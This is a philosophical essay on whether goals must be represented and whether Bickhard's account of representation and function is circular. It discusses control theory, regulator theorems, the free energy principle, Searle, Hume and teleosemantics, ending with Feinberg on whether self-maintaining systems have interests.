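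Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, show that the principle's models need to do very little. They can be interpreted as beliefs about the outside world, but these beliefs change on their own and make no real use of observations. Similarly, a well-made clock keeps in step with the sun without detecting it.

### The Watt governor

Philosophers had already argued about whether regulators contain representations, using the example of James Watt's governor, a device from early steam engines. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms that end in heavy balls. As the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and the arms rise. A linkage from the arms then partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine.

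In 1995 Tim van Gelder contrasted Watt's governor with an imaginary one that measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve. He denied that Watt's governor works this way or that its arms represent the speed. The angle of the arms corresponds to the speed only when the engine runs steadily. At other times the angle and the speed continuously affect each other, and van Gelder thought the equations for this mutual influence fully explained how the governor works without mentioning representation.

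William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle of the governor's arms does represent the engine's speed, because it stands in for the speed and the valve uses it. We need this explanation to understand why Watt connected the arms to the valve. If the arms lag behind a sudden change in speed, Bechtel can say they briefly misrepresent it.

Bechtel's case is reasonable if representation can be as minimal as Vehkavaara allows. But he and van Gelder were arguing about whether the engine's current speed is represented, and a representation of a goal would have to stand for the speed the engine ought to have.

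Watt's governor doesn't even have a single target speed. When the spindle turns steadily at Ω radians a second, the angle θ of arms of length *l* satisfies

$$\cos\theta=\frac{g}{l\Omega^2},$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With arms 25 centimetres long, the angle is about 52° at 76 turns a minute and 37° at 67. If the engine has to drive more machinery, it needs more steam, so the valve must stay further open and the arms must hang lower. That is possible only if the engine runs more slowly. The engine might therefore settle at 76 turns a minute under a light load and at 67 under a heavy one. The mill owner may have wanted exactly 70, but no part of the governor stands for that number.

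### A model for every regulator

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that covers every good regulator, simple or not. They do this by changing what it means to have a model, so that a regulator has one if an observer can consistently interpret its states as beliefs about its surroundings.

Suppose, for example, that the thermostat that switches at 19 and 21 °C controls a room that warms by one degree at each step with the heating on and cools by one degree with it off. Starting at 19 °C with the heating on, the system cycles through four states: 19 and on, 20 and on, 21 and off, 20 and off. An observer who considers any temperature from 19 to 21 °C good can make this table.

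| State of the thermostat | What it "believes" the temperature is | What it "wants" the temperature to be |
|---|---|---|
| Heating on | 19 or 20 °C | 19, 20 or 21 °C |
| Heating off | 20 or 21 °C | 19, 20 or 21 °C |

The beliefs that the observer attributes to the thermostat change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who thinks a room is at 19 or 20 °C and heats it by a degree should expect 20 or 21 °C. If the sensor then registers 21 °C, the thermostat switches to the state that the observer interprets as "20 or 21 °C". This is less precise than it could be, but Virgo and colleagues allow a believer to forget things, as long as it doesn't rule out the true possibility.

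In general, let *R* be a set of combinations of regulator state *x* and environment state *y* that the system never leaves once it is in it, and let *G* be the set that the observer counts as good. The belief and the goal that go with state *x* are

$$\psi(x)=\{y:(x,y)\in R\},\qquad \phi(x)=\{y:(x,y)\in G\}.$$

The regulator succeeds if *R* is not empty and lies inside *G*. The theorem is that this happens exactly when the regulator has consistent beliefs according to which its goal is always satisfied.

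Unlike Conant and Ashby's theorem, this one lets an observer attribute a goal to the regulator as well as a model of the world. But the goal is only the observer's good set in another form. An observer who would tolerate anything from 15 to 25 °C could attribute the same beliefs but a different goal to the same thermostat. Virgo and colleagues say that the norms and beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent.

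They also accept that some of these models are trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so any belief we attribute to it can never change. A detective's state changes with every clue, so interpreting it as knowledge about the case is much more informative. Many organisms and robots fall between the two.

Virgo and colleagues suggest that letting the good set contain all the states in which the system still exists might eventually reduce the observer's role. This would suit Vehkavaara, since the system's stake in continuing to exist would then set the standard, and its beliefs about its surroundings would come afterwards. The proof by Virgo and colleagues already starts with a good set and derives the beliefs from it.

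### Agents that take instructions

Richens and colleagues want a result that depends less on interpretation. They study artificial agents that receive a goal as an instruction, such as reaching one place and then another. They assume the agent does nearly as well as the best possible agent on every goal with up to *n* stages. They prove that anyone who observes such an agent's choices can work out roughly how its world behaves.

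Suppose we want to know how often a door opens when a robot pushes it. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve either by betting that the door will open more than 30 times in 100 pushes or by betting that it won't. A competent robot takes the better bet. If we raise the number until the robot changes its bet, we learn roughly how often the door opens.

If an outcome has probability *p*, and the agent's chance of success is never more than a fraction δ below the best possible, the error in the recovered probability is at most

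$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For *p* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.24 for goals with 11 stages and 0.07 for goals with 101. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the method still recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals. The original proof assumes the agent can see the whole state of its world, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that see only part of it.

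This is the strongest of the control results, since a trivial model wouldn't allow anyone to predict what happens next. But the model is of the world, not of the goals. The agent receives its goals as instructions, so the proof assumes that the agent can take in a description of a goal and can't also show that every goal needs a description. Richens and colleagues say they have shown only that the agent's policy encodes the model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also prove that an agent that aims only at the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without such a model. A bacterium deciding when to tumble seems closer to that agent than to the robot at the door.

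### Does an end have to be present to guide anything?

Another argument starts from the old puzzle of how a goal state that doesn't exist yet can guide behavior. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought the present error, the gap between the system's current state and its goal, was enough. Others think something in the system must represent the goal itself, even in organisms without minds.

*On the naturalisation of teleology* (García-Valdecasas, 2021) argues that ends are real causes in nature and that self-organisation doesn't account for them, because self-organising processes tend to use up the energy and materials that sustain them. A system with an end of its own must resist this tendency, act on its own behalf, and be an individual that benefits from what it does. García-Valdecasas thinks that Terrence Deacon's autogen, the imaginary chemical system that stops its own reaction by enclosing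 itself in a shell, shows how such systems could arise.

In a 2024 paper, García-Valdecasas and Deacon went further and described the autogen's constraints as representing its end. The arrangement of molecules persists while the reaction is stopped, and later channels new reactions into producing the same arrangement. The existing arrangement therefore determines which future state the process will restore, much as a plan does.

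This explains how an end can have effects without backward causation. But a seed crystal also causes more of its own arrangement to form, and few people would say that it represents the larger crystal. García-Valdecasas and Deacon can answer that a crystal doesn't preserve itself by limiting its growth, and doesn't benefit from growing. That is a good reason to think that the autogen has an end and the crystal doesn't, but not yet a reason to think that the autogen represents its end.

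A representation should be able to be wrong. Suppose a foreign molecule gets into the autogen's shell. If the autogen then fails to re-form, it is hard to see what it was wrong about. If it re-forms with the molecule as a working part, it has either made a copying error or acquired a slightly different end, and nothing in the autogen determines which. Similarly, nothing in a thermostat whose contact has been knocked out of place determines which temperature it was supposed to keep. It seems that the autogen can be fully described as a constraint that restores itself, without saying that it represents anything.

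The physicist and biologist Howard Pattee had a stronger candidate for a representation, the gene. He argued that life depends on symbols that control the dynamics of matter. He drew on John von Neumann's work on machines that reproduce themselves. Such a machine contains a description of itself, which it copies without interpreting and also follows to build a new machine. Cells do both with DNA. The DNA triplet GAA stands for glutamate, one of the building blocks of proteins, but only because the cell has machinery that connects the two. The cell builds that machinery by reading its own DNA.

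Genes are much more like symbols than an autogen's arrangement is, but they mostly specify molecules. *E. coli* has a gene for the protein CheY, but no known gene stands for finding food or staying alive. A cookbook can likewise specify every dish a restaurant serves without including the goal of keeping the restaurant in business.

Human red blood cells are a more direct example. They lose their DNA before they enter the bloodstream, yet for about four months they pump out ions that would otherwise make them swell and burst. Pattee could fairly reply that the pumps wouldn't exist if genes hadn't specified them, and that a system without symbols couldn't evolve very far. But both replies are about how such a cell came to exist, so a cell could still maintain itself without a symbol for doing so.

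### What representing a goal makes possible

A better argument comes from psychology and starts from what some animals can do. The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi holds that a goal in the strict sense is an anticipatory representation, one that represents a state of the world before that state exists and can guide behaviour towards it. He accepts that evolution and design give systems ends that nothing in them represents, but classes these as functions or "pseudo-goals".

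A woman in Leeds who wants to live in Lisbon can't be following a present stimulus, because Lisbon isn't around her. She can compare Lisbon with a better job in Leeds before she has tried either. She can learn Portuguese now because she will need it in two years, even though learning it doesn't bring her nearer to Portugal. If rents in Lisbon double, she can settle for Porto before she moves. *E. coli* can't do any of this. It has to meet a gradient before it can follow one, and it can't decide that another sugar would have suited it better.

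The same state, her idea of Lisbon, affects which language she learns, how much she saves and which news she reads, and also lets her recognise that she has arrived. This is much better evidence of a represented goal than a thermostat's set point, which only controls one switch.

Experiments can detect the difference in animals. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food pellets. They then fed some of the rats pellets away from the lever and made them ill afterwards, which gave them an aversion to the pellets. When these rats could press the lever again, they pressed it less than the others. The lever no longer delivered pellets, so the rats couldn't have learned during this test that pressing now led to something unpleasant. The natural explanation is that they represented the pellets as the result of pressing and no longer wanted them.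 Adams later found that rats that had pressed the lever 500 times during training, instead of 100, kept pressing despite the aversion.

Psychologists call the first kind of pressing goal-directed and the second a habit. The results support Castelfranchi's view that represented goals are real and affect behaviour, but they also show that the same action can continue without a represented goal guiding it. The habit developed because pressing had produced food, so it arguably still has a function, even though the rat no longer adjusts its pressing to what it wants. If Castelfranchi replies that habits don't have goals in the strict sense, he and Bickhard disagree mainly about the word "goal". Bickhard's explanation requires something that can set a standard without being a representation, whether or not we call it a goal.

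Defenders of Castelfranchi's view could answer that only a represented goal sets an exact standard. The woman would survive equally well in Lisbon, Porto or Leeds, so self-maintenance can't explain why arriving in Porto by mistake would be a failure. This is right, so an account of human error can't rely on survival alone. But a theory can still begin with simpler standards and use them to explain the first representations, some of which could later represent goals.

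In *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?*, Schlicht (2018) draws a similar distinction between being directed at something and representing it, which are usually assumed to be the same. He argues that whole organisms are directed at things, while mental states and the mechanisms behind them do the representing. A simple creature can therefore pursue something in its surroundings without representing it, but an organism needs representations to be directed at something that doesn't exist.

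This makes Castelfranchi right about the woman's plans and Vehkavaara right about the bacterium's swimming, but it puts the boundary in slightly the wrong place. A bacterium in water without food still runs and tumbles in a way that would help it find some. If it is looking for food, it is directed at something that isn't there, and Schlicht would have to say that it has a representation. He could reply that it isn't directed at anything until it meets an attractant. The machine that digs in a hill without gold raises the same difficulty, since nothing in it represents gold. Representation seems to be needed for singling out a particular absent thing, such as a flat in Lisbon, but not for merely continuing without success.

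In an account of natural agency, Djedovic (2020) also opposes the view that agency must begin with represented goals. Fermín Fulda had argued in 2017 that this view wrongly forces us to treat bacteria as either mere machines or thinkers. He proposed that an agent is a system that can respond to its surroundings as opportunities or obstacles for what it is doing, and that this ability comes in degrees. His proposal fits bacteria well, but it needs an independent account of what makes something an opportunity for a bacterium rather than just a cause of its movements. The bacterium's stake in its own survival could provide one.

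### Does everything that lasts expect to last?

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle would extend beliefs and goals far beyond animals. It applies to systems that persist, which means that they keep returning to a limited range of states. The principle measures how unusual a state *s* is by its "surprise", −log₂ *p*(*s*). A body temperature that occurs half the time has a surprise of 1 bit, and one that occurs once in 1,024 readings has a surprise of 10 bits. Free energy is a quantity that is never smaller than surprise:

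$$F=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(\eta)\,\|\,p(\eta\mid s)\big]-\log_2 p(s).$$

Here η is the state of the outside world, *q* is the belief about it that a theorist attributes to the system, and the first term measures how far that belief is from the best one. A system that keeps free energy low therefore has accurate beliefs and stays in its usual states. On this description, goals are a kind of expectation. The body "expects" to be at 37 °C and shivers or sweats to make that true.

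If these expectations were literally representations, every self-maintaining system would represent its goal, and Bickhard could not start his account from a system without representations. The main objection is that the expectations belong to the theorist's model. In 2022 Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues examined the Markov blanket, the set of variables that the principle uses to separate a system from its surroundings. The idea comes from statistics, where a variable's Markov blanket is the set of other variables in a model that carry all the relevant information about it. They argued that treating the blanket as a real boundary in nature requires further assumptions that don't come from the mathematics. A similar objection applies to the attributed beliefs. A physicist can calculate a planet's orbit by finding the path that gives a certain quantity a stationary value, but that doesn't mean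 the planet compares paths.

Virgo and colleagues developed their theorem partly to remove some of the approximations in Friston's argument. They see a resemblance between the two results but don't know whether there is a precise connection. In their version, at least, the observer's role is explicit.

Another difficulty is where the probabilities come from. If *p*(*s*) describes how the system behaves in the long run, whatever state it settles into becomes the expected one. A patient whose temperature stayed at 40 °C permanently would eventually count as expecting it. Treating every attractor as a goal has the same problem, since a system could hardly fail to meet its goals for long. A theorist can avoid this by taking the probabilities from healthy people, but that uses a standard of health to choose the expectation, so the expectation can't set the standard.

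Defenders of the principle often say that a system only behaves "as if" it held these beliefs. That claim is easier to defend, and Bickhard can accept it. A physicist may describe a candle flame as if it expected to go on burning, whether or not anything in the flame represents burning.

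## Does defining function first avoid the circle?

Nothing in control theory or the free energy principle shows that all goals must be represented. But Bickhard's account could still be circular if one of its definitions implicitly depends on representation. We can check this by putting the definitions in order and looking at what each one depends on.

### Seven definitions

| Term | Definition | Earlier rows it uses |
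|---|---|---|
| 1. Far-from-equilibrium system | A system that persists only while energy or matter flows through it | None |
| 2. Self-maintenance | Such a system's contribution, by its own activity, to the conditions it needs to exist | 1 |
| 3. Function | A process serves a function for a system if it helps to maintain that system | 1, 2 |
| 4. Natural self-interest | The stake a self-maintaining system has in maintaining itself by its own activity | 1, 2, 3 |
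| 5. Control goal | The condition at which a switch stops or leaves the process it controls | None |
| 6. Indication | A state indicates a process if it makes it possible for a switch to start that process | 5, for "switch" |
| 7. Representation | An indication that an interaction would end in a certain internal state, which is false if it wouldn't | 5, 6 |

No definition uses a term from further down the table, so there is no obvious circle. But some of these words have ordinary meanings that involve minds, and a reader might rely on those meanings without noticing. We can check for this by replacing each of those words with an invented one and seeing whether the later definitions still work.

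We could replace the word "interest" with "zorp" and say that every self-maintaining system has a zorp, meaning only that it will fall apart unless its own activity helps to keep it going. Rows 5 to 7 would work exactly as before. Someone who concludes that a flame wants to burn has gone back to the ordinary meaning of "interest", and nothing in the table supports that conclusion.

The definition of "function" also avoids the circle. A part has a function if other processes "presuppose" its contribution, which means only that they can't serve their own functions without it, and serving a function is already defined in row 3.

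The word "indicates" is riskier. On Bickhard's definition, even the safety catch on a hedge trimmer can indicate something. Releasing the catch lets the trigger start the motor, but the motor stays off until someone pulls the trigger. The released catch therefore indicates the motor to the trigger, though it does not describe the motor. The pointers to a frog's possible actions and their internal outcomes require only this kind of indication.

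The word "false" first appears in row 7. If we replace it with an invented word, the row still describes a real kind of state, one that links an interaction to an outcome that may or may not follow, so the definition isn't circular. But putting the definitions in the right order doesn't establish whether such a state should be called false.

The definitions in the table also fall into two groups. Rows 5 and 6 use nothing from rows 1 to 4, so one can define a thermostat's control goal without referring to flames or cells. Anyone who wants self-maintenance to provide the standard for a switch has to connect the two groups.

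A sceptic might object that whoever writes the definitions already represents things. Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, faces a similar worry because he has to use language to explain language. He answers that the problem is "expository and not logical". Likewise, rocks that formed before anyone could speak don't depend on the words geologists use to describe them.

### Who decides what counts as a function?

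Searle is much less helpful to Bickhard on row 3, because he holds that functions are "never intrinsic but are always observer relative". A screwdriver has its mass regardless of anyone's attitudes, but it is a screwdriver only because people made it or use it as one. He thinks hearts are similar. It is a fact of nature that the heart pumps blood and that circulation helps the animal survive. But when we call pumping the heart's function, we judge the heart by the value we place on survival. If we valued glorifying God with thumping noises above all else, the noisiest heart would be the best one.

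If this is right, the circle returns, because someone who values survival presumably has some idea of it, and functions would then depend on a mind that already represents things. This isn't a problem for Searle, who takes the mind's ability to represent as given and uses it to explain money and marriage. But it would defeat Bickhard's account. He calls the danger "observer functionalism" and agrees that an explanation of representation based on it would be "viciously circular".

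Bickhard answers that an effect is functional for a pattern of activity if it makes the pattern more likely to exist in the future. The heart's pumping raises a person's chance of living through the next hour from almost zero to almost one, while its thumping noise leaves that chance unchanged. The people who valued thumping above everything would calculate the same probabilities.

Someone still has to choose the period over which survival is measured. Suppose a thicker wick raises a candle flame's chance of surviving the next minute in a draughty room from 0.6 to 0.9, but uses so much wax that the flame's chance of still burning at midnight falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The wick helps the flame over the next minute but harms it over the evening. Function therefore depends on the period chosen, much as speed depends on the frame of reference, but it doesn't depend on anyone's values.

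Searle could accept all these figures and still ask what makes them functional. He argues that functions are either ordinary causes or causes that further something we value, in which case they depend on us. Bickhard can accept the first option. He needs only a class of causes that differs from other causes whether or not anyone observes them, and contributions to self-maintenance are such a class. If Searle refuses to call them functions, Bickhard could use another word. Searle may also be right that when we speak of better and worse hearts, we express a preference for staying alive. In that case, Bickhard's explanation of error mustn't rely on this preference.

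Searle also argues from the way we talk about functions. Oars are for rowing, and rowing is pushing against water with a lever that turns on a fixed point, yet it sounds wrong to say that oars are for pushing against water with such a lever. Searle takes this sensitivity to wording as a sign that functions, unlike causes, depend on an observer. But statements about mathematical necessity are sensitive to wording too, and few people would conclude that arithmetic depends on observers. For example, it is mathematically necessary that eight is greater than seven, but not that the number of planets is greater than seven, although there are eight planets.

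### Goals that come from a designer

A thermostat's assigned goal depends on the mind of its designer or owner. Bickhard accepts that the functions of tools depend on people in this way. He thinks this is compatible with a scientific view of the world, provided that someone can eventually explain the people's minds. The dependence creates a vicious circle only if the tool's function is supposed to explain how minds can represent anything.

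The order of explanation therefore matters. If organisms have goals of their own, some organisms come to represent things, and some of those represent goals and build thermostats, then the thermostat's goal depends on the designer's and not the other way around. Appealing to the designer postpones the explanation, but that works if the chain starts with something that has goals of its own. The explanation would fail if we treated the designer's mind as a collection of little thermostats whose goals were set by another part of her mind, because that part would need the same explanation.

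The designer also matters less to the control goal than to the assigned goal. According to *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality*, intentions shape an artefact in two ways. People deliberately give it certain physical properties, and they intend the result it then brings about. The thermostat's physical properties are enough to determine when its contact opens. If lightning melted scrap metal into an exact copy of a thermostat, the copy would have the same control goal, but nobody would have assigned it a goal.

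Vehkavaara requires a representing system to have some goal, norm or purpose, though it needn't be the system's own. If the control goal is enough for this copy to represent the room as cold, then representation doesn't require natural self-interest, because the copy has no stake in its own existence. If the control goal isn't enough, the copy and the ordinary thermostat differ in whether they represent anything, although they are physically identical. Bickhard objects to this kind of difference when selection theorists deny that the duplicate lion's organs have functions.

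Vehkavaara comes close to accepting the first option when he says that the origin of the goal doesn't matter to the concept of interactive representation. He adds that a system needs a natural self-interest as well as representation to be part of the world of living signs. This is consistent, but it gives self-interest a smaller role than one might expect. Self-interest distinguishes a bacterium's representations from a thermostat's, but it isn't what makes either of them representations.

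### Does selection presuppose usefulness?

Bickhard also argues that the selection account is circular. He says that selection can favour a new trait only if the trait is already useful, and that usefulness is itself a norm. If so, selection theorists derive the norm of function from an earlier norm that they haven't explained.

But we can describe selection without mentioning usefulness. Suppose 100 dark mice and 100 pale mice live on dark rock, and owls catch 20 of the dark ones and 60 of the pale ones, leaving 80 dark and 40 pale. If the survivors breed equally well and their young inherit their colour, about two-thirds of the next generation will be dark. Calling dark fur useful would only summarise what the owls did and why.

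Millikan's definition of function, which Searle quotes, doesn't mention usefulness either. It refers only to what earlier copies of a thing actually did, whether or not that was their function. This also answers Bickhard's complaint that a theory based on history must lead to a regress because each function would depend on an earlier one. The history can begin with things that had the effect but no function.

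Bickhard would reply that when dark fur saves a mouse from an owl, it already serves a function, and that this is a norm whether or not selection theorists call it one. Selection theorists can accept that the fur helped but deny that it was yet supposed to help. Only people who already accept Bickhard's view of when norms begin will therefore find the charge of circularity persuasive. The two sides disagree about whether a norm arises with the first helpful effect or only after copies of the trait have spread because of that effect, and neither answer is circular.

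### Stopping and surviving

Bickhard uses a switch to show that a goal needn't be represented, and self-maintenance to explain how anything can succeed or fail. These involve different notions of a goal, and an animal can achieve its goal in one sense but not the other. For example, an animal might start eating when its stomach is slack and stop when its stomach is stretched. It might also have an indication that biting here will end in swallowing.

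| What the animal does | Does biting end in swallowing? | Does it reach its control goal? | Does it get enough food? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bites a stone | No | No | No |
| Swallows one small leaf | Yes | No | No |
| Fills its stomach with sawdust | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fills its stomach with leaves | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The animal that fills up on sawdust stops eating and starves, but an animal can also keep feeding after it has had enough. Blowflies normally stop drinking sugar water partly because of signals from the gut. In the 1950s, the biologists Vincent Dethier and Dietrich Bodenstein cut the nerve that carries these signals, and the flies kept drinking until they were enormously swollen.

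In his 1993 account, Bickhard counts an indication as false if the interaction reaches none of the indicated outcomes. By that standard, only the animal that bites the stone has a false indication. He calls the second case, where the indicated outcome occurs but doesn't satisfy the goal, an "instrumental error". Whether an indication is false therefore depends on whether an indicated outcome occurs, not on the control goal or survival. The control goal explains why the animal acts on the indication and why a failure can affect what it does next.

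This changes Bickhard's answer to the original circle. That circle depended on the assumption that a representation is wrong when it misleads the system about how to reach its goal. If the standard is whether an indicated outcome occurs, goals still play a part in how the system works, but they don't determine what is true. By his other standard, whether an action would help the system maintain itself, the animal is wrong about the sawdust, just as the frog was wrong about the lead pellet.

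The argument fails if it uses the two standards interchangeably. The animal can register that it didn't swallow the stone, but it may have no way to register that sawdust won't feed it. Even if the stone example shows that an animal detects its errors, and the sawdust example shows that its errors threaten its survival, it doesn't follow that the animal detects the errors that threaten its survival.

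Function can connect control goals and self-interest without confusing them. The stomach switch serves a function because stopping when the stomach is stretched usually leaves the animal fed and unharmed. The animal's control goal is then a means to its survival, and we can ask separately whether the indication was true, whether the animal reached its control goal, and whether reaching it helped. But Vehkavaara allows that the goals of a system's parts may become independent of the goals of the whole, or even conflict with them. The definition of a control goal therefore doesn't imply that it serves the animal's interest, so we have to find that out for each animal.

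### Loops and circles

Once an animal has representations, they help to keep it alive, and staying alive preserves the machinery that produces them. This is a causal loop, though it may resemble the old circle. Two playing cards can hold each other up, yet we can describe each card without mentioning the other. But if we define a landlord as someone who has a tenant and a tenant as someone who has a landlord, the definitions are circular, and a person who knows neither word learns very little from them.

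Bickhard's account includes many causal loops. A candle flame melts the wax that will feed it a moment later, and a heart supplies blood to its own muscle. These loops do not make the account circular, because it defines self-maintenance only by a system's effects on the conditions it needs. Representation may become one of the ways an animal maintains itself, as lungs did, without becoming part of the definition.

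A definition can avoid circularity and still fail. Suppose we define every scratch on a stone as representing that it is dry a mile to the north, so a scratch is false whenever it is raining there. This definition doesn't mention minds or observers, and it allows for error. But scratches don't represent the weather. Nothing uses them as a guide to the rain, and it makes no difference to the stone or anything else whether they are "true".

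Bickhard's definition does much better, because an animal acts on its indications and can change what it does when they fail. Still, its merits depend on whether it picks out the right cases and explains them. Searle objects that theories that define a thing's function by the effects that explain its existence pick out the wrong cases. They seem to imply that the function of colds is to spread cold germs, since colds wouldn't exist if they didn't spread them. A selection theorist might answer that spreading is a function for the virus and not for the patient. Whether or not that answer works, Searle's objection is not that the definition is circular.

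### From "is" to "ought"

Vehkavaara says that interactivism shows how "ought" can be defined in terms of "is". The standard objection comes from David Hume, who complained that writers move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining how.

Bickhard discusses a common reconstruction of Hume's argument, according to which a new word can enter the conclusion of a valid argument from facts only through a definition. We can then replace the word with its definition until only factual terms remain. For example, suppose a library calls a book "overdue" if it is still out after the date stamped in it. If a book stamped 3 May is still out on 10 May, it follows that the book is overdue. But if we replace "overdue" with its definition, the conclusion only repeats the facts about dates. It doesn't follow that the borrower ought to return the book unless we add that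 people ought to return overdue books.

Bickhard objects that not every definition supplies a phrase that can replace the defined term. Hilbert's axioms, for example, define "point" and "line" implicitly, without supplying such a phrase for either word. If norms can be defined implicitly, he argues, Hume's argument fails.

A logician might reply that, by Beth's theorem, if a theory in first-order logic (the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not") implicitly fixes what a term applies to, an explicit definition can fix it too. Bickhard answers that the theorem doesn't hold in every logic or for every class of structures, and that when it does hold, it guarantees only that the implicit and explicit definitions apply to the same things.

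Arithmetic supports him. If we start with zero and the idea of the next number, two rules fix addition for the ordinary whole numbers:

$$a+0=a,\qquad a+\mathrm{next}(b)=\mathrm{next}(a+b).$$

For example, 2 + 1 is 3, the next number after 2 + 0. Yet no first-order formula that uses only zero and "next" defines addition. Beth's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns every structure that satisfies a theory, and here we consider only the ordinary whole numbers.

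Bickhard is therefore right that some defined terms can't be replaced in the way the argument requires. But "addition" is one of those terms and it isn't normative, so being impossible to replace doesn't make a term normative. His own term "function" can also be replaced. He defines serving a function as contributing to a system's stability, so wherever he writes "serves a function", we can write "contributes to stability". The argument from implicit definition therefore doesn't help him with "function", the term he uses to introduce norms.

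Someone could also use implicit definition to defend the view Bickhard set out to avoid, by saying that goals and representations are defined together, like points and lines, so each can be used to define the other. Bickhard would rightly object that this doesn't explain how either could arise in a world that had neither. But the same objection applies to norms, because a legitimate definition of "ought" wouldn't by itself explain how anything came to be obligatory.

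Another version of Hume's point doesn't depend on definitions. The philosopher Charles Pigden compares "ought" to "hedgehog". We can't derive anything substantial about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention them, because logic doesn't produce new subject matter. Facts about hedgehogs needn't be mysterious and could consist of facts about cells, but logic alone won't get us from the facts about cells to the facts about hedgehogs. Bickhard claims only to have removed one barrier to explaining norms, and even if he has, he still needs an argument that self-maintenance produces them.

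He may not need an "ought" for the theory of representation. An indication is false if its outcome wouldn't follow, and we can call it false without claiming that the frog ought to do better. Vehkavaara's concept of natural self-interest likewise gives a standard of success without showing that the system ought to succeed.

### From success to truth

Hutto and Myin argue in *Evolving Enactivism* that basic cognition has no content, meaning that it doesn't present the world as being one way or another. They think an advantage of this view is that it avoids what they call the "hard problem of content". The problem, as Salis (2022) puts it in *The given and the hard problem of content*, is that covariance relations don't constitute content. For example, the number of rings in a tree varies with its age, but the rings aren't a claim about its age.

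Hutto and Myin deny that having a function is enough to give a signal content. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, give the example of a car whose headlights come on when a sensor detects that the light has dropped below a certain level. If the sensor gives the wrong signal, the driver may be left in the dark. Hutto and Myin accept that a signal can have the function of guiding a response and can fail at it, but they don't think this makes the signal a claim that it is dark outside. In their view, content depends on social practices.

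Mann and Pain find two demands in this objection. A representation must be able to be true or false, and it must present its object in a particular way. Someone can believe that George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch* without believing that Mary Ann Evans did, although they were the same person. Biological functions seem too coarse to distinguish between ways of presenting the same object. If all the flies that frogs' ancestors ate were small dark moving things, those successful meals don't show whether a frog represents its prey as a fly or as a small dark moving thing.

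Mann and Pain reject the second demand. Millikan has explained cases like George Eliot's without appealing to different ways of presenting the same object, so she doesn't have to find such ways in frogs. They accept the first demand and argue that she meets it, because she doesn't simply add a function to a correlation.

Their main example is the honeybee's waggle dance, which guides other workers to food. Suppose that in a certain hive, each second of waggling corresponds to a kilometre, and the angle of the dance to the direction of the food relative to the sun. A two-second dance at 40 degrees to the right then corresponds to food two kilometres away, 40 degrees to the right of the sun. The other bees' job of finding food determines which rule matters, and the dance is false if there is no food at that place. The rule still applies if most recent dances have been wrong. It also covers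 a combination of distance and angle that no bee has danced before, for which there is no past correlation.

This explains how a dance can have a definite truth condition even when it doesn't match the world. Hutto and Myin could answer that the rule only specifies where food must be for the dance to do its job. But the first demand doesn't seem to require anything more. If they want the dance to be a claim in the way a sentence is, they are asking for more than that it can be true or false.

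Miłkowski (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Content*, likewise argues that earlier theories had already solved the problem without relying on covariance alone. He accuses Hutto and Myin of holding mental representation to a different standard from language. If they applied the same standard to both, he thinks, they would have to either accept representation in basic minds or deny that words have meaning. The comparison is at least partly fair, because a spoken word is also a physical event, and anyone who thinks that social practices give it a meaning has to explain what those practices add.

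Bickhard agrees with Hutto and Myin that correspondence isn't content, but he can't use Millikan's answer unchanged, because her rules depend on past selection. He can instead answer that an indication is true or false even if the animal never tests it. That meets the first demand about as well as the bee's rule does, but it doesn't turn the indication into a claim, and it gives the frog very little to be right or wrong about.

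If Hutto and Myin are right, the last row of the table is wrong, but the first six can stay. Function and control goals would still come before representation, which would begin much later, with social practices. Hutto and Myin would then need to describe how those practices began without assuming that the participants already represented what they were doing. Otherwise, their account would be circular.

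## Is the self-interest of a self-maintaining system an interest that counts morally?

Vehkavaara's natural self-interest gives a system a standard of success, but other people may have no reason to care whether the system meets it. When a child blows out the candles on a birthday cake, a dozen flames fail by this standard, and nobody thinks the child has done anything wrong. That could be because flames have no real interests, or because their interests don't count morally. It helps to separate three claims:

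1. Something is good for a system, as still air is good for a flame.
2. The system has an interest in getting it.
3. That interest gives others a reason to act, for example by closing a window.

Vehkavaara asserts a version of the first two, and wants both to hold regardless of what people need or value. But he doesn't say that anyone owes anything to a flame or a bacterium.

It would be hard for him to add that every natural self-interest gives others a reason to act, given his suggestion that a cancer may have interests that conflict with the patient's. If both were true, a surgeon would have some reason, however slight, to leave a tumour alone, but most people would say she has none.

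### Feinberg on cars, trees and wants

Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, argues that a thing must have interests to have rights, because otherwise nobody could speak on its behalf or act for its own sake. The caretakers of the Taj Mahal have a duty to preserve it, but they don't owe that duty to the building. By contrast, when a trustee looks after money left to a dog, the dog itself is supposed to benefit.

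Feinberg thinks that a dog has interests because it has wants, and that wants require something like beliefs. A dog that wants food must take what is in its bowl to be food, or expect scratching at the door to lead to food. He imagines a creature that comes into existence already "wound up" to pursue something, without any beliefs, and denies that it would have desires. A tree has no beliefs, so on his view it has no desires and no interests.

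Feinberg distinguishes two senses of "need". A car needs petrol in the sense that it won't run without it, though an empty tank isn't bad for the car. A hungry child needs a meal in the sense that going without is bad for the child. Feinberg thinks a tree needs water only in the first sense.

Feinberg's view extends to interests the claim that goals must be represented. If he is right, Vehkavaara shouldn't call a flame's stake in burning an "interest". But Vehkavaara's explanation of representation doesn't depend on that word, so one can accept both Feinberg's view of interests and Vehkavaara's account of what comes before representation.

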